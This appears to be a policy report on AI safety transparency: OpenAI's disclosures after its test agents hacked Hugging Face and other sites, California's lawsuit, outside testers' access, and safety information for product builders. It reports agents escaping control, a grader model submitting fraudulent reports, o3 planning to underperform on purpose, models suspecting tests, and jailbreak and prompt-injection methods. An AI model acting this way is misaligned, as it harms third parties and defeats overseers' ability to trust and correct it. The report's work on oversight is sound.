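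On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a procedure for handling others. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer and have no fixed limit. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

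The procedure improves on SB 53 in one respect by covering near misses that hurt nobody. But OpenAI still decides what qualifies, and the slowest track will usually handle complex cases involving other organisations, which are the ones outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI does contact affected organisations directly, and had notified more than 100 by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

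Outsiders kept finding cases after the procedure began. On September 24, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico.

A company also cannot disclose an incident that it has not noticed. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most were from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one incident, which OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. A rule that requires publication six days after discovery achieves little if discovery takes three months. Better monitoring during tests, which OpenAI has asked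 California to require, would shorten that delay.

### The 80 incidents in California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped while telling the public that it tested models under strict control. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

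California's main allegation about transparency is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has ruled on this. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something faced by "every major AI lab". Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing, which partly supports OpenAI's reply but does not explain the alleged gap between incidents and disclosures.

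If both numbers count the same thing, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew of. But they may count different things, and several similar figures have been reported.

| Figure | What it counts | As of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | Incidents on OpenAI's public page | October 16 |
| 27 | Losses of control that OpenAI had made public, as California alleges | November 16 |
| More than 80 | Losses of control that OpenAI admitted to investigators, as California alleges | November 16 |
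| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified of misbehaving agents | September 26 |

The public page may have grown from 19 entries to 27 in a month, or California may have included incidents that OpenAI disclosed elsewhere. "Loss of control" is also the state's description, and OpenAI might apply it to fewer cases.

The number of incidents also depends on what we count. The attack on Hugging Face is one incident if we count attacks, about 700 if we count the agents that California says took part, and five if we count Hugging Face and the four other services on which OpenAI initially said that agents had used accounts. Similarly, one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved 27 summaries in which a model had planted instructions to itself, so it could be counted as 27 incidents, though this figure is unrelated to the 27 in the lawsuit. OpenAI may have given investigators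 a finer breakdown than it gave the public.

OpenAI's deadlines help narrow down the other explanations. Any case it had assigned to either of the two faster tracks by late October should have been public when California sued. So if the state's figures are right and comparable, most of the more than 50 missing cases were on the slow track, had only just been discovered, did not qualify in OpenAI's judgment, or were overdue. Only overdue cases would break the company's promise, although a large number of cases that did not qualify would be evidence that its criteria are too narrow. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the number of cases on each track and the number it had rejected.

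California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each committed eighty violations, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The court orders California is seeking would matter more than the penalties. The Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to make the company change its business practices.

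The lawsuit may also affect what other developers choose to reveal. California's account of missed warning signs closely resembles the one OpenAI published in August, so a lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been safer publishing less. This is a good reason to make such reports compulsory, since a company that volunteers them now takes a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. But it does little to justify dropping the case, because California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information that the state had demanded.

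### Models that never reach the public

The model most responsible for the attack would probably never have appeared in a public document if nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI had no plans to release it, so it would not have needed a system card or a public report under SB 53. The Transparency Index would not have covered it either, because it scores only one flagship model per company. Law officers also tend to think in terms of releases. When 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* stated that the company had "released" an experimental model in July, although the model had been used only inside OpenAI.

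A report on a released model can also be a poor guide to how the same model behaves under test. OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards in its customer products, to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. At a hundredfold difference, 10,000 unprotected runs would produce as many break-ins as a million protected ones. The ratio comes from one hacking test and may differ greatly in ordinary work, but it shows why a system card that describes only the protected version can leave out most of the danger.

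European regulators may soon have to decide whether their rules cover internal tests. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, Europe's much stronger inspection powers would do little to address the kind of failure that prompted the investigation.

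Charnock and colleagues propose reports that would cover models a developer uses only internally, with a public summary and confidential detail for auditors and regulators. One of OpenAI's later incidents involved the kind of privileged work that most worries Charnock and colleagues. Forlini reports that on October 6 a model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

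The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, not doing privileged work, so a rule that covered only models in internal use could have missed them. The rule would need to extend to training and evaluation. The division that Charnock and colleagues propose would still work well there. A developer could tell the public which tests it runs with reduced safeguards, whether it monitors them, who can stop them and how many serious alerts they have caused. Auditors could see the alerts themselves and the decisions that followed.

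Such reports would also have to arrive quickly. The confidential summaries that SB 53 requires are usually due every three months, but the break-in started only 14 days after the June 27 alert. Even the procedure that OpenAI adopted in September might have been too slow. If the clock had started on June 27, the six-day track would have led to publication around July 7, the day the tests resumed, and the 12-day track around July 15, two days after the attack ended. An auditor with a standing right to see serious alerts could have read the June 27 alert the same day and asked why the test was still running.

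## Outside researchers testing the models

Few outsiders have a standing right to see anything inside an AI company. Most test whatever the developer gives them, for as long as it allows, and some developers give more than others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined whether three of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The institute had access to the full internal reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Even if all four had behaved equally well, it would have known less about GPT-5, because it could not fully check whether that model had considered cheating or had suspected a test.

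Skill matters too, but for the most experienced testers access is currently the tighter limit.

### Levels of access

Software testers call a program a black box if they can only give it inputs and observe its outputs, and a white box if they can examine everything inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies these terms to AI. Grey-box access gives the tester some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access gives the tester information about how the company built and deployed the model.

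| What the tester gets | What the tester can establish |
| --- | --- |
| The public interface | Which faults ordinary users could meet; filters and limits on use may hide what the model can do |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its filters |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model failed at a task or held back, and whether it planned to deceive |
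| The weights and internal signals | Whether retraining brings out hidden abilities, and what happens inside the model as it works |
| Company records | Whether the company's own tests were sound and its claims about safeguards are true |

To measure how much a model could help with dangerous tasks, testers need a version without safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model. If the public version refuses all 200 of a tester's requests for help with a dangerous virus, the tester learns that the safeguards withstood those requests, but not how much help the model could give without them. If the helpful-only version answers most of the same requests well, only the safeguards keep the public from getting that help, and the company should protect the model accordingly.

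Time also limits what a tester can find. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a testing company, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more than 20 working days, testers could design methods for that model and repeat tests that had gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to risk, so that a minor update might need only black-box testing, while a large jump in ability might justify giving testers access to the model's internals.

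At present, outsiders often get only black-box access, and Brundage and colleagues describe anything deeper as "highly limited".

### Two rivals exchange tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and released the results that August. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but OpenAI otherwise used Anthropic's public API.

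| OpenAI's test | Design | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 never revealed it |
| Refusing forbidden requests | 60 questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Stating facts without web access | Short questions, and questions about real people | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; OpenAI's models answered more often and made more errors |
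| Scheming | 13 simulated tasks that tempt the model to lie or cheat, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; there was almost no difference between the companies |

The 70% refusal rate could mean that Claude was either careful or unhelpful. On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If that ratio were one to one, a model that refused 70 of 100 questions would give 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that answered everything would give 50 of each. The model that answered everything would be more useful to someone who checks the answers, but more dangerous to someone who doesn't.

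Interpreting the scores took skill. An automated grader had judged the models' responses to forbidden requests, and OpenAI's staff read through many of the apparent failures. They concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 came from the grader's mistakes. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to disguise discrimination, and Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful criteria for choosing tenants. The grader marked this as a failure. A tester who published the raw scores would have overstated Claude's weakness.

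The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI had designed several of the tests to make its own models fail. One test replayed conversations that human testers had devised against particular models. The Claude models did very well on it, but OpenAI warned that they might have other weaknesses it had not tested for.

The scheming test shows why testers want to read a model's reasoning. In one task, o3 was led to believe that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored too well, and its reasoning included a plan to answer some questions wrongly on purpose. Someone who saw only the answers would have taken o3 for a weaker model. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret because it often didn't mention deception, even when the model went on to deceive. Running each task 100 times can also miss rare behaviour. A model that schemes in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of not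 scheming in any of 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰).

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models mostly confirmed what OpenAI already suspected. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI replied that these results broadly matched its existing research priorities. It found Anthropic's choice of situations more novel, including tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

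In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were most vulnerable when an attacker rephrased a forbidden request as a question about the past. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had historically been most effective, both Claude models listed them and added a remark about the value of education, while o3 and o4-mini resisted. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude was regularly sycophantic too, and sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

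Rival developers are more skilled at this kind of testing than almost anyone else, but this exercise covered only models that were already public, so it could not affect the decision to release them. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish findings on its models, which may have made both more tactful. Access could also be withdrawn. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of the Techzine article, notes that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use.

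### METR's review of four companies

METR obtained much deeper access for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which examined the risk that AI agents inside a company might act against the company's wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared unpublished information, including how their staff used AI agents, how the companies monitored those agents, and some incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

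METR and the four companies agreed the terms in advance. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report of more than 300 pages on all four. METR explained in its announcement, included in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, that each company could decide which of its non-public evidence went into the public report.

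This arrangement probably persuaded the companies to reveal more, since they could share information with METR without showing it to competitors. The drawback is that METR may have based some conclusions on evidence that readers cannot see. METR faced the same problem when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato of METR afterwards listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that they had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack on similar terms.

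METR also had to rely on what the companies told it. It concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies stated that they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. Such training might have made the reasoning look honest when it wasn't. METR's own experiments also supported its conclusion, but to check the companies' statement, it would have needed to inspect their training records.

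Even so, METR says that the access let it estimate an upper limit on the danger "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It reviewed each company's systems as a whole, including models the public had never seen. It argues that repeating such reviews periodically would work better than assessing each model at release. This approach suits the risk because it can cover models that were never meant for release, such as the most capable of those that attacked Hugging Face.

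In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anyone or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Sato likewise said the GPT-5 evaluation was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". The Frontier Risk Report went much further than those earlier projects, but the companies still took part voluntarily.

### Researchers without an invitation

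A company that chooses its testers will overlook people who might have found a flaw. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, around 2,200 people tried to make eight language models give improper responses, such as false statements or a hidden credit card number. The companies agreed to supply the models but did not choose the testers. Each tester had 50 minutes, and Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, counted more than 17,000 conversations.

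The event involved far more people, from a much wider range of backgrounds, than any company's group of invited testers, but they had very little time and only the models' ordinary inputs and outputs. It was a good way to find faults that many people could come across by chance, but not those that take an expert several days to find.

Researchers who work alone also risk losing their accounts or being sued, because companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They also asked companies to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for that work. Universities or non-profits could vet the researchers so that companies don't protect only those they favor.

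Criminals could pose as researchers. The rules limit this danger by denying protection to anyone who uses a flaw to harm people or never reports it. But a company often cannot tell a researcher from a criminal during the test, so vetting matters more for the promise about accounts than for the promise about lawsuits.

Protected researchers still need somewhere to send their findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company reporting programmes that accept a broad range of them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared system would help because the same flaw can affect models from different companies. In the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, rewording a request as a question about the past worked on the Claude models, on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and at least once on o4-mini. A researcher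 who discovered this trick on one company's model and told only that company would have left the other's exposed. Sharing would also spread the trick to more people, so the system would need to send reports of serious flaws to developers first and publish them later.

The broad scope would also address the complaint that some reward programmes set up under the White House pledges excluded ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

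### What government institutes add

The UK AI Security Institute can do several things that an independent researcher cannot. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it can compare companies and track changes over time. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the institute works closely with national cybersecurity and defence science agencies and that developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

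One of its measurements is how long its staff take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that this rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, although every system tested still had some weakness. The change affects who can usefully test a model. Suppose that a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute of searching. If the search takes T minutes on average, the chance of success within t minutes is

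1 − e^(−t/T).

| Average time needed | Chance of success in 50 minutes | Chance of success in a 40-hour week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 400 minutes | 12% | More than 99% |

A session like the one at DEF CON would therefore have been enough to get past the earlier model's safeguards but usually not the later model's, even for a tester as skilled as the institute's staff. As safeguards improve, testing depends more on experts who have time to keep trying.

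The institute also makes testing easier for others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent testing groups already use Inspect, its free evaluation software. The institute belongs to a network, with members in Africa, Asia, Australia, Europe and North America, that completed its first guide to good practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

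However, the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models had just come out. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House later dropped the request, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

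Many testers get fewer than 17 days with a model before release, so a gap of this length can mean missing the release altogether. The institute lost access because of a third party's decision. Its skill had not changed in those 17 days, and neither company is known to have complained about its work.

Better access would not solve every problem with testing. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that models often suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model may behave well during the test and differently afterwards, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding this. Testers can find the suspicion in the model's reasoning if the model writes it down. Otherwise, they need to detect it from the model's internal signals, which requires deep access and methods that researchers are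 still developing.

### Cost, security and goodwill

Developers have reasonable objections to giving more outsiders access. Their staff must prepare the access, answer questions and supervise testers, often just before a release, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues reply that common standards would shorten negotiations over terms, and that a company could appoint one person to deal with all its testers. OpenAI found its exchange with Anthropic straightforward to run, though it also wanted more standardisation. Cost is a weak objection from a company that can afford to train a leading model. Delay is a stronger one, because a company that waits an extra month may lose customers to a rival.

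Security is a more serious concern. A tester with access to word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. People who test for several companies could also accidentally carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues want companies to borrow precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a tester does and reading rooms on the company's premises. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of secrecy and discussing unreleased models only by codename.

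These precautions deal with leaks better than with accidents. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which the institute gave AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had restricted internet access and added live monitoring, and it resumed most of its work. Outside testing can therefore cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, and a developer is entitled to ask how a tester will contain its model. But OpenAI's own tests led to the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping testing inside the company doesn't guarantee safety either.

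Too few people know how to do this work. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that whether it could carry out evaluations for others would depend on hiring enough talent without neglecting its research. Shared software such as Inspect reduces the labour of running tests, but someone must still notice when the grader is wrong. More encouragingly, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK institute has recruited leading technical staff while paying less than private companies.

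The remaining objection, from critics of the companies, is that testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may soften their findings or lose their access. METR takes donations to fund its work but acknowledges that AI companies give it free access and computing credits. One answer is to agree on the terms before anyone knows what the testers will find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from the research group GovAI, recommends that independent evaluators work inside each company continuously, with access like an employee's. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns. According to GovAI, the chief executives of frontier AI companies had recently committed to hosting such assessments.

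That commitment is voluntary, and given the record of the White House pledges, it seems wise to wait and see what the companies do. The UK institute has not asked for compulsory powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute's aim as contributing expertise to shared standards. A legal right of access would protect testers better than a promise, but the European Commission, which has the power to evaluate models itself, will still need people able to do it.

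### Whether access or skill is scarcer

For proprietary models, lack of access currently limits outside testing more than lack of skill does. The UK institute and METR have staff who find flaws that developers missed, and both have been able to conclude more when companies shared more information with them. Giving them a month instead of a week, or the full reasoning of every model instead of only some, would improve their work.

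Anyone can examine the weights of a downloadable model for as long as they like, but what they can learn is limited by their skill, time and computing power, and by any records the developer has kept private.

A shortage of skilled evaluators could soon become the main limit on outside testing of proprietary models too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for more evaluators. GovAI wants continuous assessment of at least three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned. Assigning two people to each subject at each of the four companies that METR reviewed would require 24 full-time experts, none of whom could work for the companies they were assessing.

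## Companies that build products on other firms' models

Outside testers mostly examine models on their own, but many people use those models inside a product that another company has built. The product builder gives the model new instructions, private data and the ability to take actions, and any of these can introduce faults that the model's developer could not have tested for. Product builders publish much less about safety than the leading developers. European law entitles them to documentation on the models they use, but that documentation need not include the results of safety tests.

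### A model, a platform and a shop

HubSpot sells marketing and sales software to businesses. Its Breeze product lets them create agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in other software. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). HubSpot adds instruction templates, tools and a connection to the business's records, and the business fills in the details. For example, an online furniture shop might set up an agent to read customers' emails and approve small refunds.

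| Safety fact | Who must pass it on | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the model obeys instructions hidden in text it reads | OpenAI to HubSpot | HubSpot lets the agent issue refunds, and an email tricks it into paying a thief |
| Whether OpenAI tested the model with its own filters switched on | OpenAI to HubSpot | HubSpot relies on a protection that its product lacks |
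| When the model will change | OpenAI to HubSpot, HubSpot to the shop | Earlier tests no longer apply, and nobody repeats them |
| Which actions need a person's approval, and how to stop the agent | HubSpot to the shop | The agent acts unsupervised, and staff cannot halt it quickly |
| What the agent does and which data it can reach | The shop to HubSpot | HubSpot tests for the wrong job |
| Complaints and near misses | The shop to HubSpot, HubSpot to OpenAI | Other businesses suffer the same fault |

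Some invented figures show what a missing fact can cost. Suppose that 2% of malicious emails would trick the model into approving a refund. HubSpot's filter stops 90% of those, and a shop employee who must approve each refund stops 80% of the rest. If these layers fail independently, the share of malicious emails that succeed is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004,

or 4 in 10,000. If the shop starts the agent automatically without realising that this skips the approval step, 20 in 10,000 succeed. Now suppose that OpenAI measured the 2% with a filter that HubSpot's version lacks, and that the true figure is 10%. Then 100 in 10,000 succeed. The layers may also share weaknesses, since an email that deceives a filter may deceive an employee too.

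A builder could easily make the mistake about the filter. OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack that a model can behave much more safely with ChatGPT's instructions and software, but a product builder replaces both with its own. A builder could also plausibly make the mistake about approval, because Breeze requires approval by default but agents that start automatically can act without it. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent.

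In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, could follow instructions hidden in the text of a malicious web page, and that a crafted link could extract data from services connected to the browser. Perplexity has published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of Comet itself.

### The AI Agent Index

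The index covers 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. Twelve are chat products, five operate a browser or device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its underlying model, the controls for stopping it and eight items on safety. They used public documents, demonstrations and emails from the companies, and ran no tests of their own.

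| What the maker disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reward or procedure for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card covering the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Of 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party tests for three and no information about such testing for 23. The makers of the other four may have mentioned a test without describing it. HubSpot, for instance, names a company that tried to break into Breeze but doesn't give the company's methods or results.

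The four system cards cover ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The three agents with documented outside tests come from OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies train their own models, so no agent built on another firm's model had either a system card or documented outside testing. Four is a high count, because the entry for Claude Code cites a section on agents in the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, and elsewhere Staufer and colleagues count only two cards devoted to an agent. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 agents have the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no published safety evaluation of the agent.

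Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they could find no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" when the question did not fit. Safety accounts for 240 of the index's 1,350 entries but 135 of its 227 blanks. So 56% of the safety entries are blank, compared with about 8% of the rest.

One of the eight safety items is whether an agent has had any known incidents. Only eight agents had, so the blanks for the other 22 may mean that there was nothing to report. Without that item, at least 113 of the remaining 210 safety entries (54%) are still blank.

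Like the study of the White House pledges, the index cannot show how much companies did in private. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% replied and only four offered substantive comments. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly could easily have said so, but a busy one might have ignored an email from academics even if it had done the testing. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), also found ample information on abilities and little on safety.

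### What the models' developers publish

GPT-5 received far more outside scrutiny than any product in the index built on another firm's model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the American and British government institutes and Microsoft's red team examined it before release. At least one outside tester had continuous access for two to three weeks, and at least one could use a version without safeguards. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute praised how Anthropic tests its models for scheming. Developers still leave a lot undisclosed, as the Transparency Index showed.

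A product builder can use these reports to choose a model. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a good report on one of these models can inform many builders, and many products can be affected if a fault in the model goes undetected. Nine agents let customers switch between models from different companies, so their builders would have to test the agent with each model to know how it behaves.

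### What European law gives a builder

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model must document it for companies that intend to build on it. The aim, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, is to give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its rules of use, its size and design, how it works with other software, and the type and origin of its training data.

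That list omits evaluation results and adversarial testing, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI*, which sets out what developers of the most powerful models must prepare for regulators. The *Model Documentation Form*, a template that accompanies the EU's code of practice, makes similar distinctions item by item. For example, regulators can ask how a developer looked for bias in its training data, but the developer need not tell builders.

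Developers that sign the code promise to supply, on request, any further information a builder needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, normally within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*. HubSpot could use this to ask how often a model obeys hidden instructions, but it would have to know that the rate matters, and OpenAI could refuse to reveal trade secrets. The chapter requires developers to keep their documentation current and save old versions for ten years, but it does not require them to warn builders before an update. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

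The rules are stricter for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. If the furniture shop adapted its agent for recruitment, it would take on the legal duties of a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in 2026, would then require HubSpot to tell the shop about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. HubSpot could avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn Breeze into a high-risk system. The shop would also have to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help it needs to comply.

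Such agreements may be hard to obtain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a high-risk system built on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT. Microsoft may not have full information about GPT to pass on. A builder that rents a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer. Agents add to the difficulty because they choose tools while running. An agent may consult a search engine whose owner does not know that the search engine has become part of a high-risk system.

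Schnurr warns that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk uses such as medicine if their duties are unclear or excessive. The warning is reasonable, but Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they could benefit from lighter duties.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, first released its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023 and later extended it beyond model developers. Its checklist for models with downloadable weights divides the work as follows.

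| Party | What the guidance asks of it |
| --- | --- |
| Model provider | Test for misuse, with outside help; tell builders about suitable uses, limitations and precautions; offer safety tools |
| Model adapter, which retrains a model for a purpose | Add safety measures for that purpose; keep or strengthen the original safeguards |
| Hosting service | Review a model's documentation; act on reports of misuse; monitor models that it runs itself |
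| Application developer | Add filters and tests for the particular use; label AI-generated content; monitor the product and respond to incidents |

The Partnership on AI asks developers that offer frontier models through an interface to monitor the risks of combining these with other models and to notify partners of significant incidents. The second request adds to the EU's minimum documentation, which has no item for incidents.

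The guidance is voluntary, and the Partnership on AI concedes that safeguards for a particular use can be expensive for small organisations. Its map of the supply chain also fits the furniture shop poorly, because it groups businesses that use an application with chatbot users and medical patients. The shop decides which emails its agent reads and whether an employee checks the refunds, and someone has to tell it that these are safety decisions.

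### Shared tools

A small company can use existing tests and filters instead of writing its own. Meta's Purple Llama project offers free safety tools, including Llama Guard, a model that classifies another model's input and output as safe or unsafe. The product builder's software sends each message or reply to Llama Guard and can block any classified as unsafe. The UK AI Security Institute offers Inspect, free software for running tests.

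Such tools are available, but there is very little evidence that product builders use them. The Partnership on AI recommends Purple Llama but gives no figures on its use. The documented users of Inspect are testing organisations, not product builders. Among the builders discussed here, HubSpot appears to be the only documented user of such tools. Staufer and colleagues report that it uses Purple Llama to protect Breeze, but HubSpot has not published how well the protection works. Other companies may use the same tools without announcing it, since a builder has little reason to tell attackers which filter they must get past.

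Using a shared tool well also takes some skill. A general filter might block an obvious request for a weapon but pass a polite email asking a shop for a refund it doesn't owe, because the wording is harmless. Writing a test for such emails requires knowing the shop's refund policy.

### Documents or reliable defaults

One reply is that builders need safe products more than documents. The furniture shop will probably never read a system card. If HubSpot requires approval for every refund by default and makes that setting hard to turn off, the shop has that protection whether or not anyone there understands it. Consumer agents tend to have built-in safeguards, while platforms for building agents usually make them optional. That leaves the decision to customers, who are often less expert than the company running the platform.

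The reply is convincing for the shop but much less so for HubSpot, which has to choose the defaults. HubSpot cannot decide which refunds need approval without knowing how often the model makes mistakes or obeys an attacker. Defaults can also fail in unusual cases, as Hugging Face found when commercial models' safeguards blocked its investigation of the July attack. Its staff knew how to run a different model themselves, but a less skilled company might have been unable to continue.

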